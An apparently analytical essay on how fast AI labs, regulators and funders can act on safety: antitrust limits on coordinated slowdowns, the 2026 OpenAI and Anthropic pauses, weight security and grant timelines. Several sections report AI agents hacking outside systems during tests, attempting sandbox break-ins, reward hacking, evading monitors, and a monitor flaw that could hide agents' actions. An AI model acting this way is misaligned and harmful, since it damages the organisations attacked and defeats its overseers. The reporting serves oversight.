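Most other safety cooperation is much less risky. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, sharing reports of incidents and near misses, exchanging alignment methods, pooling computing power for safety work, and setting technical standards. Some of this already happens. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has an arrangement for sharing information. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety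 for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver to talk about it (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express).

The closest official guidance is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity from the two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The agencies said that sharing technical information about threats and defences was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. But as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out, the statement doesn't necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

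David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law already protects more than this. He says that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition, and he cites the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows competitors to restrict themselves where a legitimate joint project requires it. His argument is attractive because a disaster could harm competition far more than a short delay, but a company that relied on it would depend on a judge sharing its view of the danger.

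The law can also punish rivals for agreeing on too little safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for working together on emissions technology and then agreeing not to do better than the legal minimum. AI developers that set a common safety standard should therefore leave every member free to exceed it.

### What government permission would change

The quickest form of permission is a business review, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Stanley Woodward, who runs its antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. A favourable review would make a federal case unlikely, but it would not stop customers, smaller competitors or state governments from suing. Companies can invoke the 1993 National Cooperative Research and Production Act in court, but Holland & Knight describe its protection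 as partial. It mainly limits the damages that registered joint ventures have to pay.

An exemption passed by Congress could protect companies from all these lawsuits. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Current and former antitrust officials were mostly sceptical. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under Biden, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. That is a good answer for companies that want to share test results, but it doesn't help companies that want to delay their next models together.

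The policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggests using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims. The agreement he proposes would cover shared security practices, outside evaluation and a procedure for coordinated delays. The government used this power in the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment. That agreement took about three months, from the first public meeting in May 2020 to the final text in August. This is probably much faster than passing a new law, though the government would have to want the agreement first.

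### The attempts of 2026

The table lists the main attempts to slow AI development collectively. The dates for legislation are estimates.

| Attempt | Whom it binds | Who checks | When it could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nobody | Nobody | No date |
| Amodei's plan, September | Anthropic, and OpenAI by its own promise, to admit evaluators | Embedded evaluators | Evaluators within months; common limits have no date |
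| White House accord, September | Six companies, but not legally | Outside auditors and board committees | As soon as each company complies |
| Amodei's five principles, November | Developers at or near the frontier, if Congress passes a law | A public agency or testers it licenses | Probably 2028 |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal, November | Companies that agree to it | Nobody named | No date |

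The employees who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the ability to slow down later, rather than a slowdown now. They also wanted an international effort to build the tools for this, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Such tools might include ways to verify that a rival has stopped training. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, but neither had to change anything to do so.

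Amodei's September plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take the first. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he did not endorse any specific policy. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November, so the first step took it at most 11 weeks. The other two steps would do more to slow development, but they depend on governments as well as rivals.

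On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. An auditor who visits occasionally is a weaker check than an embedded evaluator, though, because a company can change a lot between visits. The accord's advantage is that it includes Google, Meta and xAI, which had not promised to admit embedded evaluators when Anthropic and OpenAI did.

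Amodei's November essay moved from voluntary steps to law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises his five principles:

- Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and disclose serious incidents.
- A public agency, or testers it licenses, would test and audit models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
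- Developers would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- Models that reached set levels of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security.

The most important change is that the authorities could intervene before a model reaches customers, which would have been necessary to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. A law would also remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law aren't making an agreement with each other. Amodei would let states pass stricter rules in many areas, and companies that followed the federal rules could still be liable for damage caused by carelessness.

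A federal law would be slow to take effect, however. California's frontier AI law took effect about a year after the bill was introduced in January 2025. At that pace, a federal bill introduced in January 2027 would take effect in early 2028. Anthropic's June framework would then give developers six months, until the middle of 2028, to hire an independent evaluator. In September, Amodei worried about what a swarm of agents might be able to do within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, the law would come too late for the danger that prompted it, and only voluntary measures or emergency powers could work in time.

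Some critics think his principles are too weak even if Congress acts quickly. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A ban would avoid deciding how safe each new model must be, but somebody would still have to define superintelligence and check that nobody was building it.

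On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities, with the limits rising as safeguards improve. OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor what its models do.

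A shared measure would help rivals see whether anyone was breaking an agreement, and Amodei welcomed the idea for a similar reason. But perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model divides that text into pieces. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, who presented the idea, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published figures on its own internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

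Altman and Brockman's plan has no enforcement body and gives governments no specific role. That makes it legally awkward, because an agreement between competitors about how capable their products may become is close to what Holland & Knight warn about. OpenAI can talk to rivals about monitoring without a waiver, but would probably want one before agreeing on a capability limit.

### Do these rules protect incumbents?

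Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thinks they want to keep out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting a few companies with shared commercial interests write the rules under an antitrust waiver. David Sacks called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel.

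Safety rules can favour large companies. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its recent pace, but 10 per cent for a developer with revenue of $500 million. Amodei responds by limiting his rules to developers at or near the frontier, which would spare most small companies. A rule that holds back the most capable models would also burden the leaders most and give everyone else time to catch up. Only a new company that reached the frontier with little revenue would have good reason to complain about the cost.

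Private agreements deserve more suspicion than laws. As aicentral argues, a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences whether its competitor's next model can pass. Leading developers could choose tests that favor their own methods, or share information only with each other. A public agency that set the thresholds and published its reasons would reduce these risks, though companies would still lobby it.

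Ferguson's objection is strongest when companies ask for both a law and a broad exemption. If Congress set the pace for everyone, the companies would have much less to agree on privately. They might reasonably want an exemption until the law took effect, but they could accept one that expired on a fixed date.

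## From decision to changed practice inside a developer

Even if rivals agreed to slow down, each developer would have to change what its engineers and computers do. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic could stop training almost at once. The repairs that let them start again took up to six weeks, moving staff to safety work took weeks or months, and protecting models from theft by a hostile state will probably take years.

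### The pauses of 2026

The table gives dates for the main responses. "Noticed" means the date on which the developer itself understood that it had a problem.

| Response | Event | Noticed | Decided | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | 11–13 July | 20 July | Not public | Not public | After two weeks, by 18 August |
| OpenAI holds back its largest training run | 11–13 July | 20 July | Not public | By 18 August | 28 August |
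| OpenAI delays its Astra model | Test results | By 7 August | By 7 August | By 7 August | 3 September |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber tests of its models | From April | Late July | By 23 July | 23 July | By 31 August |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training | From April | Late July | Not public | Not public | Mostly by 31 August |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 20 September | 20 September | 20 September | 20 September | 1 October |
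| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Not public | By 28 September | By 28 September | Successor released 17 November |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | None | – | By October | November | January 2027 at the earliest |

Several dates are missing because companies often announce a pause only after it has started. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, after the two weeks had passed.

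### Stopping and restarting

OpenAI immediately halted its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet after it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then went through the affected jobs one at a time. Some could resume under the new controls, but engineers had to change others first.

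The two-week pause was only part of the disruption. It covered reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and when OpenAI announced it, the company's largest planned run was still on hold, along with many jobs involving Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. Counting from 20 July, the disruption lasted at least 39 days, nearly three times as long as the pause. However, Fortune (2026) noted that smaller training runs, other research and work on customers' products continued.

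OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to notice its own part in it, almost no time to make the first decision, and more than five weeks to restart the large run. Engineers first had to build stronger sandboxes, separate risky jobs from the internet and from each other, and remove potentially vulnerable shared services. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new systems first, so the work it most wanted to continue lost less time. Money doesn't explain the five-week delay, since experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, very little for a company of its size.

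The new monitoring system should make the next emergency stop faster. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first flagged it. According to OpenAI's own account from August, staff have to make the pause themselves, although Fortune (2026) described it as automatic. The pause therefore depends on staff being awake and willing to interrupt their colleagues' work.

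OpenAI also tested whether its models had become safer. It gave them very difficult tasks from the evaluation that led to the July attack, along with a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model running without its usual safeguards, attempted a break-in in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, though OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and Astra can often detect that it is being tested.

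### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, another OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. This time the company paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and fixed the weaknesses they found before resuming on 1 October. The pause was probably shorter than the summer pause because engineers had already built much of what they needed and agents did much of the searching for weaknesses.

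A quick repair may also be incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, disclosed further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

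A fix doesn't protect users until it reaches them. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version at the time. Users of the standard release remained exposed for roughly seven months after the correction.

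Pausing internal use can slow the repairs too, because it takes the best models away from the people doing the work. OpenAI's engineers now rely heavily on AI agents to write code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a survey that asked the company's researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent. OpenAI must have made some exceptions to its pause in September, since it used agents to test its defences.

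### Withholding a model

A developer can withhold a model with one decision, but replacing it takes longer. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had fallen short on honesty, among other things. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI wanted it to be better at staying within the limits users set and at telling them what it had done.

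OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after news of the cancellation. Customers who had expected a new model in October got one two and a half to seven weeks late, depending on when in October the launch would have been.

The delay to the original Astra is harder to measure because the planned release date was unclear. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI had told the White House it was delaying the release. The first customers got access on 3 September. If OpenAI had intended to release the model in late August, the delay was only about a week.

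### Finding and disclosing old incidents

Developers can take months to notice an incident in their own records. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems in tests dating back to April, but the company found out only after OpenAI disclosed its own case on 21 July. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 records of cyber tests and published its findings on 30 July, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). The search took nine days at most, so Anthropic could probably have found the incidents much earlier if it had looked. Two of the three organisations did not know about the break-ins until Anthropic told them.

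Other disclosures were slower. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a test in May, and that Google revealed this only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. By 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected to its agents. Each of these organisations lost time it could have used to check its systems for damage.

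Anthropic responded to its incidents with narrower pauses than OpenAI's. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that the company paused internal cyber tests only briefly but external ones until late August. Before resuming, it required outside testers to use isolated computers, keep them off the internet by default, and monitor the models throughout. A developer can change its own procedures by instructing its staff, but for external tests it also has to get other organisations to change theirs.

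Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks after finding problems in more than 10 per cent of its training exercises. These included "reward hacking", in which a model gets credit for a task without really doing it. The company rebuilt its training system and added protection against rewarding models for evading monitors. Most exercises had resumed by 31 August, but others were still on hold pending human review or further system updates.

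The security problems were easier to fix than the models' behavior. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task and to motivated reasoning, in which they found justifications for what they were already inclined to do. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models. A company can disconnect a test from the internet in an afternoon, but nobody can predict how long it will take to remove tendencies like these, which may persist through several generations of models.

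### Moving staff and computing power

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The move began in April, according to Fortune, although some reports presented it as a response to the July incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that product teams also stopped developing new features and that some pretraining researchers worked on security and safeguards. Each reassigned team had to meet set criteria before ending its security work. Criteria like these make it harder for a manager to call people back as soon as a product falls behind.

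OpenAI's documented weeks of work on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent from January to September 2026, through both hiring and transfers. Growth accelerated after July, but OpenAI did not say how much of the increase came after the attack. The company counts this work itself, and even after the rise, safety could still have only a small share of its researchers.

Engineers who move to a new team need time to learn the work. Suppose a company moves 100 engineers to security and each works at half speed for the first four weeks. Over six weeks they do 400 person-weeks of useful work instead of 600, and over a year they do 5,000 instead of 5,200. A short transfer spends much of its time on learning, so it matters a lot whether people stay.

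Computing power is easier to move, since a manager can reassign chips within hours. OpenAI has reportedly shifted 5 to 10 per cent of its computing power to safety. Whether that is a lot depends on what counts as safety. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. At that rate, monitoring work that uses 25 to 50 per cent of OpenAI's total would take up all of the shifted computing power, leaving none for research into why models misbehave.

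A developer may also fail to deliver computing power it has decided to give to safety work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and former employees told reporters that the team had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI had not published a schedule for keeping the promise, so outsiders could not tell that it was behind until employees left and talked.

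### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Unlike the other pauses, Anthropic's delay was not caused by an incident or a suspected one, according to Amodei. He wanted more time to protect the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and to improve its alignment. Anthropic may still have seen worrying behavior. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing Axios, reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic considered some of their unreleased models harder to control in internal tests than earlier ones.

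The delay stopped only the pretraining of Anthropic's next generation of frontier models. Amodei says the delay is "at least six weeks", though a move from November to January could mean just under five weeks to 13. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the essay also listed two other restraints. Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse detection software, and it had limited internal use of one frontier model until it finished more tests.

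Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* presented the release pause as current. But Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, so the pause had presumably ended for those models or had never covered them.

Customers kept access to every existing model, and Anthropic continued smaller-scale research that Amodei expects to "make up some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Continuing this work is reasonable if the danger comes mainly from training a much larger model in systems that aren't yet secure. It is less reassuring if small experiments produce better training methods, because the delayed model could then be more capable than the one Anthropic would have started in November.

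Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security work indefinitely, and it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Most of the first group came from the teams working on reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). These transfers probably slow capabilities more than the earlier transfer of product engineers, since those teams advanced the frontier. If nobody is counted twice, Anthropic moved at least 270 people over the year.

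Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes what they are working on:

- Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar ones.
- It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
- It is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, partly written by Claude.
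- It is improving its reinforcement learning exercises and pretraining data.
- It is checking whether major new training methods are safe, and whether people can still monitor the resulting models, before using them.

The figure of 18,000 issues is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were. Amodei says the scale is typical of what AI is now finding across the industry. If so, other developers have thousands of similar problems, and some may not have looked for them yet.

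Anthropic has not published a test for whether its progress by January is good enough to end the delay, although it set such criteria for its reassigned teams in the summer. The decision therefore rests on the judgement of leaders who will be bearing the expense of idle plans while Google releases models.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and using it for research on improving later models' capabilities. Safety and security staff can use the model as soon as Anthropic clears it for internal use. Two weeks is enough for a planned set of tests, but OpenAI needed about two months to understand the network traffic its engineers first saw in May. Amodei says Anthropic could lengthen the wait over time.

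### Protecting model weights from states

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model on other chips and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't get it back. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described five levels of protection. The first should stop amateurs, and the second should stop most professional attackers who make a modest effort. The third should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. The fourth is meant to protect against ordinary operations by the most capable states, and the fifth against operations that those states treat as a top priority.

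A developer can quickly start improving security by keeping fewer copies of its model weights and giving fewer people access to them. The highest security levels take much longer to reach, because they need specialised hardware, isolated networks and probably help from national security agencies. Nevo and colleagues thought that defending against the most capable states would require much more investment over the following years. *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast written as a story by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, placed its fictional leading American developer at only the second security level in early 2026.

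Anthropic took 20 months to put an intermediate security standard into effect. It promised the standard in September 2023, for models above a certain level of danger, and implemented it in May 2025. The standard was meant to stop criminals and most other attackers, but it expressly excluded sophisticated state programmes aimed at Anthropic. The company might have finished sooner in an emergency, since for part of that time it had no model that needed the protection.

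Some of the work is also outside a developer's control. Most of Anthropic's chips are in buildings owned by companies such as Google and Amazon, and it orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If a new safeguard has to be designed into a data centre, a decision in November 2026 might first protect a training run between late 2027 and mid-2028. Six extra weeks can help Anthropic finish restricted clusters it had already begun, but that is far too little time to design and build a new safeguard into a data centre.

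A pause in training also doesn't protect weights that already exist. A state could steal the model Anthropic uses today while the company waits to train the next one. Developers that expect to need the fifth level in 2028 would have to start on it well before they have a model that justifies the expense.

### Can outsiders verify a delay?

Delaying a training run leaves much less evidence than stopping one that has begun, which leaves records of idle chips and lower power use. Anthropic hadn't announced a November date for pretraining before it said it had missed one, so outsiders can't compare the delay with an earlier public plan. The run might have been late anyway because the data or software wasn't ready. SpaceX was also due to finish delivering computing capacity in December, which could have made January a convenient time to start. There is no evidence that either was the real reason,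 but a sceptic can't rule them out from the essay.

Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its October filing and had told Axios about it by 24 November, so it did not invent the delay for the essay.

Securities law gives the company a strong reason to be truthful about this. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue over an important false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Amodei's essay came after the listing, so investors suing over it would usually have to prove securities fraud, which requires showing that he knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The law gives listed companies some protection for forecasts, such as a January start, but much less for false claims about what they had already planned.

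A false statement matters in court only if a reasonable investor would have considered it important. Anthropic could argue that nobody would have traded on a delay that costs a few billion dollars, because that is small for a company worth more than a trillion. Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial" would make this harder to argue. False statements about motives are harder to challenge in court. If Anthropic really had planned to start in November, shareholders would find it very hard to prove that late data mattered more to the decision than safety.

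Embedded evaluators could check more of this. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff for its study of Anthropic. An evaluator with similar access could look for planning documents and chip requests from before October and confirm that engineers had changed jobs. It might still miss private conversations about why the date moved. Somebody must also ask evaluators to return and check, as the unverified patches at OpenAI show.

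A developer could make delays easier to verify by telling its evaluators the planned start date of each large run several months ahead. If it later announced a delay, the evaluators could publish how far the start date had moved without revealing anything about the model. The developer could cheat by setting dates it never expected to meet, but it would have to do so before knowing which runs it would want credit for delaying, and its evaluators would notice if every run started late.

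## How quickly a funder can approve a grant

Funders are often short of staff, though unlike AI developers they have no training runs to halt and no rivals about to overtake them. A fund that specialises in small grants can approve a grant within days or weeks, while large foundations often take months and public agencies about half a year. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, has more money available than its staff can find and assess projects for. Anthropic's founders and employees could give far more, but most of them can't sell the bulk of their shares until 2027.

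### From idea to payment

Suppose a researcher wants $400,000 to test whether AI models can hide their reasoning from monitors. The money reaches her in five steps.

1. She applies, or a grantmaker hears about her work and asks for a proposal.
2. The grantmaker checks her plan and budget and talks to people who have worked with her. He may suggest a larger budget or an extra hire, or make the second half of the grant depend on early results.
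3. He writes a recommendation for senior colleagues or the donor. They have less time and know less about the subject, so even a grant that looks obvious to him may need a long explanation.
4. Lawyers check that the funder may pay her, and both sides sign an agreement.
5. The funder transfers the money. If she has no organisation of her own, a university or charity may have to receive it for her, which means another contract.

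Funders publish times for different parts of this process, so their figures are hard to compare.

| Funder | Published time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, call for technical safety research, 2025 | Two weeks | The reply to a 300-word enquiry |
| Fast Grants, for Covid-19 research, 2020 | 48 hours | The decision on a grant of $10,000 to $500,000 |
| US National Science Foundation | Six months, then about 30 days | The scientific decision, then financial and legal checks |

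Coefficient Giving's two-week response was only a refusal or an invitation to write a full proposal. People setting up smaller funds complain that the big ones take months in total. Fast Grants could decide in two days partly because its applicants already had university posts and laboratories, which a new AI safety group doesn't have. The National Science Foundation needs longer because it asks outside experts to review proposals. The UK's AI Security Institute took about as long as the National Science Foundation with its Alignment Project, which invited proposals in July 2025 and announced its first 60 grants in February 2026.

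### Grantmaking capacity

Grantmaking capacity is the amount of funding that a funder's staff can find, assess and approve in a given time. Over a year it is roughly

(staff hours ÷ hours per grant) × average grant.

In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year with money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It also advised dozens of other donors. It told job applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that when it hired one fewer person, that money usually sat in an account for another year.

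Coefficient Giving had also closed an open call for proposals on AI governance, because it wanted its staff to spend more time creating organisations. To create one, a grantmaker has to identify a gap, write a plan, recruit a founder and help the founder get started, which takes far more time per dollar than assessing an application or renewing a grant. Coefficient Giving made the change because it now expected advanced AI sooner and nobody was sending good applications for many of the gaps it saw. For example, it wanted more outside auditors and better technology for verifying agreements between developers.

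A hypothetical foundation illustrates how much staff time such a change would take. Its five grantmakers each spend 1,200 hours a year on grants and the rest of their time on advice, hiring and strategy. Together they spend 6,000 hours a year on grants.

| | Assessing applications | Creating organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per attempt | 30 | 400 |
| Attempts that lead to a grant | 1 in 4 | 2 in 3 |
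| Hours per grant | 120 | 600 |
| Grants per year | 50 | 10 |
| Average grant | $0.6 million | $1.5 million |
| **Total approved** | **$30 million** | **$15 million** |

Creating organisations instead of assessing applications halves the money the foundation can give away. If staff time is the only limit, the change is worthwhile only if each dollar given to a new organisation does more than twice as much good as a dollar given to an applicant. But suppose the foundation receives only 80 applications a year, of which 20 deserve a grant. Staff spend 2,400 hours assessing them and award $12 million in grants. They can use the other 3,600 hours to create six organisations and give them $9 million, so the foundation gives away more by doing both.

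Applicants may also wait a long time before anyone assesses their proposals. If the team does nothing but assess applications, it can handle 200 a year. If 250 arrive, 50 are left over at the end of the year, and the next applicant waits three months before a grantmaker opens her proposal. After another year like that, the wait is six months. To shorten it, the foundation can hire more people, spend less time on each proposal or take fewer applications, for example by closing a call. Closing a call is hard on applicants, but it spares them a long wait for a refusal.

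The easiest way for a funder to increase how much it can give is to make larger grants. If it doubled its average grant without doing any more checking, it would give away twice as much. But this favours big organisations that grantmakers already know, whether or not those organisations would make the best use of the money.

### Are grantmakers the bottleneck?

A shortage of grantmakers can leave projects worth funding waiting for assessment. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker says the organisation regularly rejected plausible proposals or left them in the queue because nobody had time to evaluate them. In March 2026, the same person estimated that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full time on investigating AI safety grants, but spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If that many people had $1 billion in total to give away, each would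 be responsible for about $17 million to $33 million.

Most people who say there is a shortage of grantmakers are trying to recruit them, so they have a reason to emphasise it. But they do seem to have trouble hiring. In May Coefficient Giving extended a deadline because too few people had applied, and it often hires fewer people than it planned. It has hired some generalists straight from university, but it needs experienced managers before it can hire many more.

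One sceptic calculated that if about 1,400 people work on AI safety and governance, there is already one grantmaker for every 23 to 47 of them, which seemed like plenty. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, that the ratio was not very informative, and that the number of people who could do useful work if funded mattered more. The sceptic objected that this could include almost anyone. Neither number is enough to work out how many grantmakers are needed, because renewing 40 grants to well-run groups takes far fewer people than starting 40 new groups.

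A more practical objection came from a donor who sometimes assesses grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That fund appoints temporary assessors, who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. The donor named five established organisations, including METR, that could in his view each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving needed more staff to pay them. Coefficient Giving gave several possible reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money:

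- It wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving and can't find enough other donors.
- It could use more money, but less effectively than other projects could.
- It has grown since its last grant, and nobody has had time to look at it again.
- It is in the queue for a larger grant.
- It has just received one, and the news hasn't spread.

Only the third and fourth reasons involve a shortage of grantmakers, and the funder might resolve many of those cases by quickly reviewing groups it already knows well. But these five organisations could not solve the larger problem, because $50 million is only 5 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expected to give from Good Ventures in 2026.

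Good projects may also be scarcer than people to assess them. Coefficient Giving's decision to recruit founders suggests that it wasn't receiving enough strong proposals. In that case, experienced people might do more good by leading projects than by looking for others to lead them. The usual counterargument is that a grantmaker can fund many people's work. Suppose a researcher becomes a grantmaker and directs $30 million a year, and that one person's research costs $250,000 a year. Each year's grants pay for 120 person-years of work. Even if nine-tenths of the money would have been granted anyway, the grantmaker has added 12 person-years of research and given up one of their own. But this calculation assumes that capable people are available to hire. It also treats every year of research as equally valuable, which undervalues an exceptional researcher's work.

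The bottleneck claim is more convincing for new organisations, where somebody has to spend months finding a founder and shaping a plan, than for groups with a good record and a clear use for more money.

### When the donor or the law says no

Grantmakers usually spend other people's money, so a donor can rule out a whole field however strong the proposals are. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas, including research on whether digital minds could have interests. Other donors can fund these areas, but they first have to learn enough about them to choose good proposals.

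Losing a donor altogether is worse. The FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed, committed about $132 million in its first four months in 2022. His cryptocurrency exchange collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned, and some grantees never received money they had been promised. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, says in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. But raising money from several funders takes time, because a charity has to answer each funder's questions.

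American charity law also affects how quickly funders can make grants. A private foundation must generally pay out about 5 per cent of its investment assets each year, but it faces extra rules on its grants. If it funds a company, it must first investigate the company and then collect reports on how it spends the money. It must get the tax authority to approve its selection procedure before it gives individuals grants for study or travel, and it may not earmark grants for lobbying. A large foundation can prepare for these rules, but a new donor who wants to pay an independent researcher next month may not have time.

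Many donors instead use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which they recommend grants. The law sets no minimum payout for these accounts. Donors receive their tax deduction when they put money in, so they have no tax reason to grant it quickly. The charity handles much of the paperwork, but someone still has to choose the grants.

### Shares that cannot yet be sold

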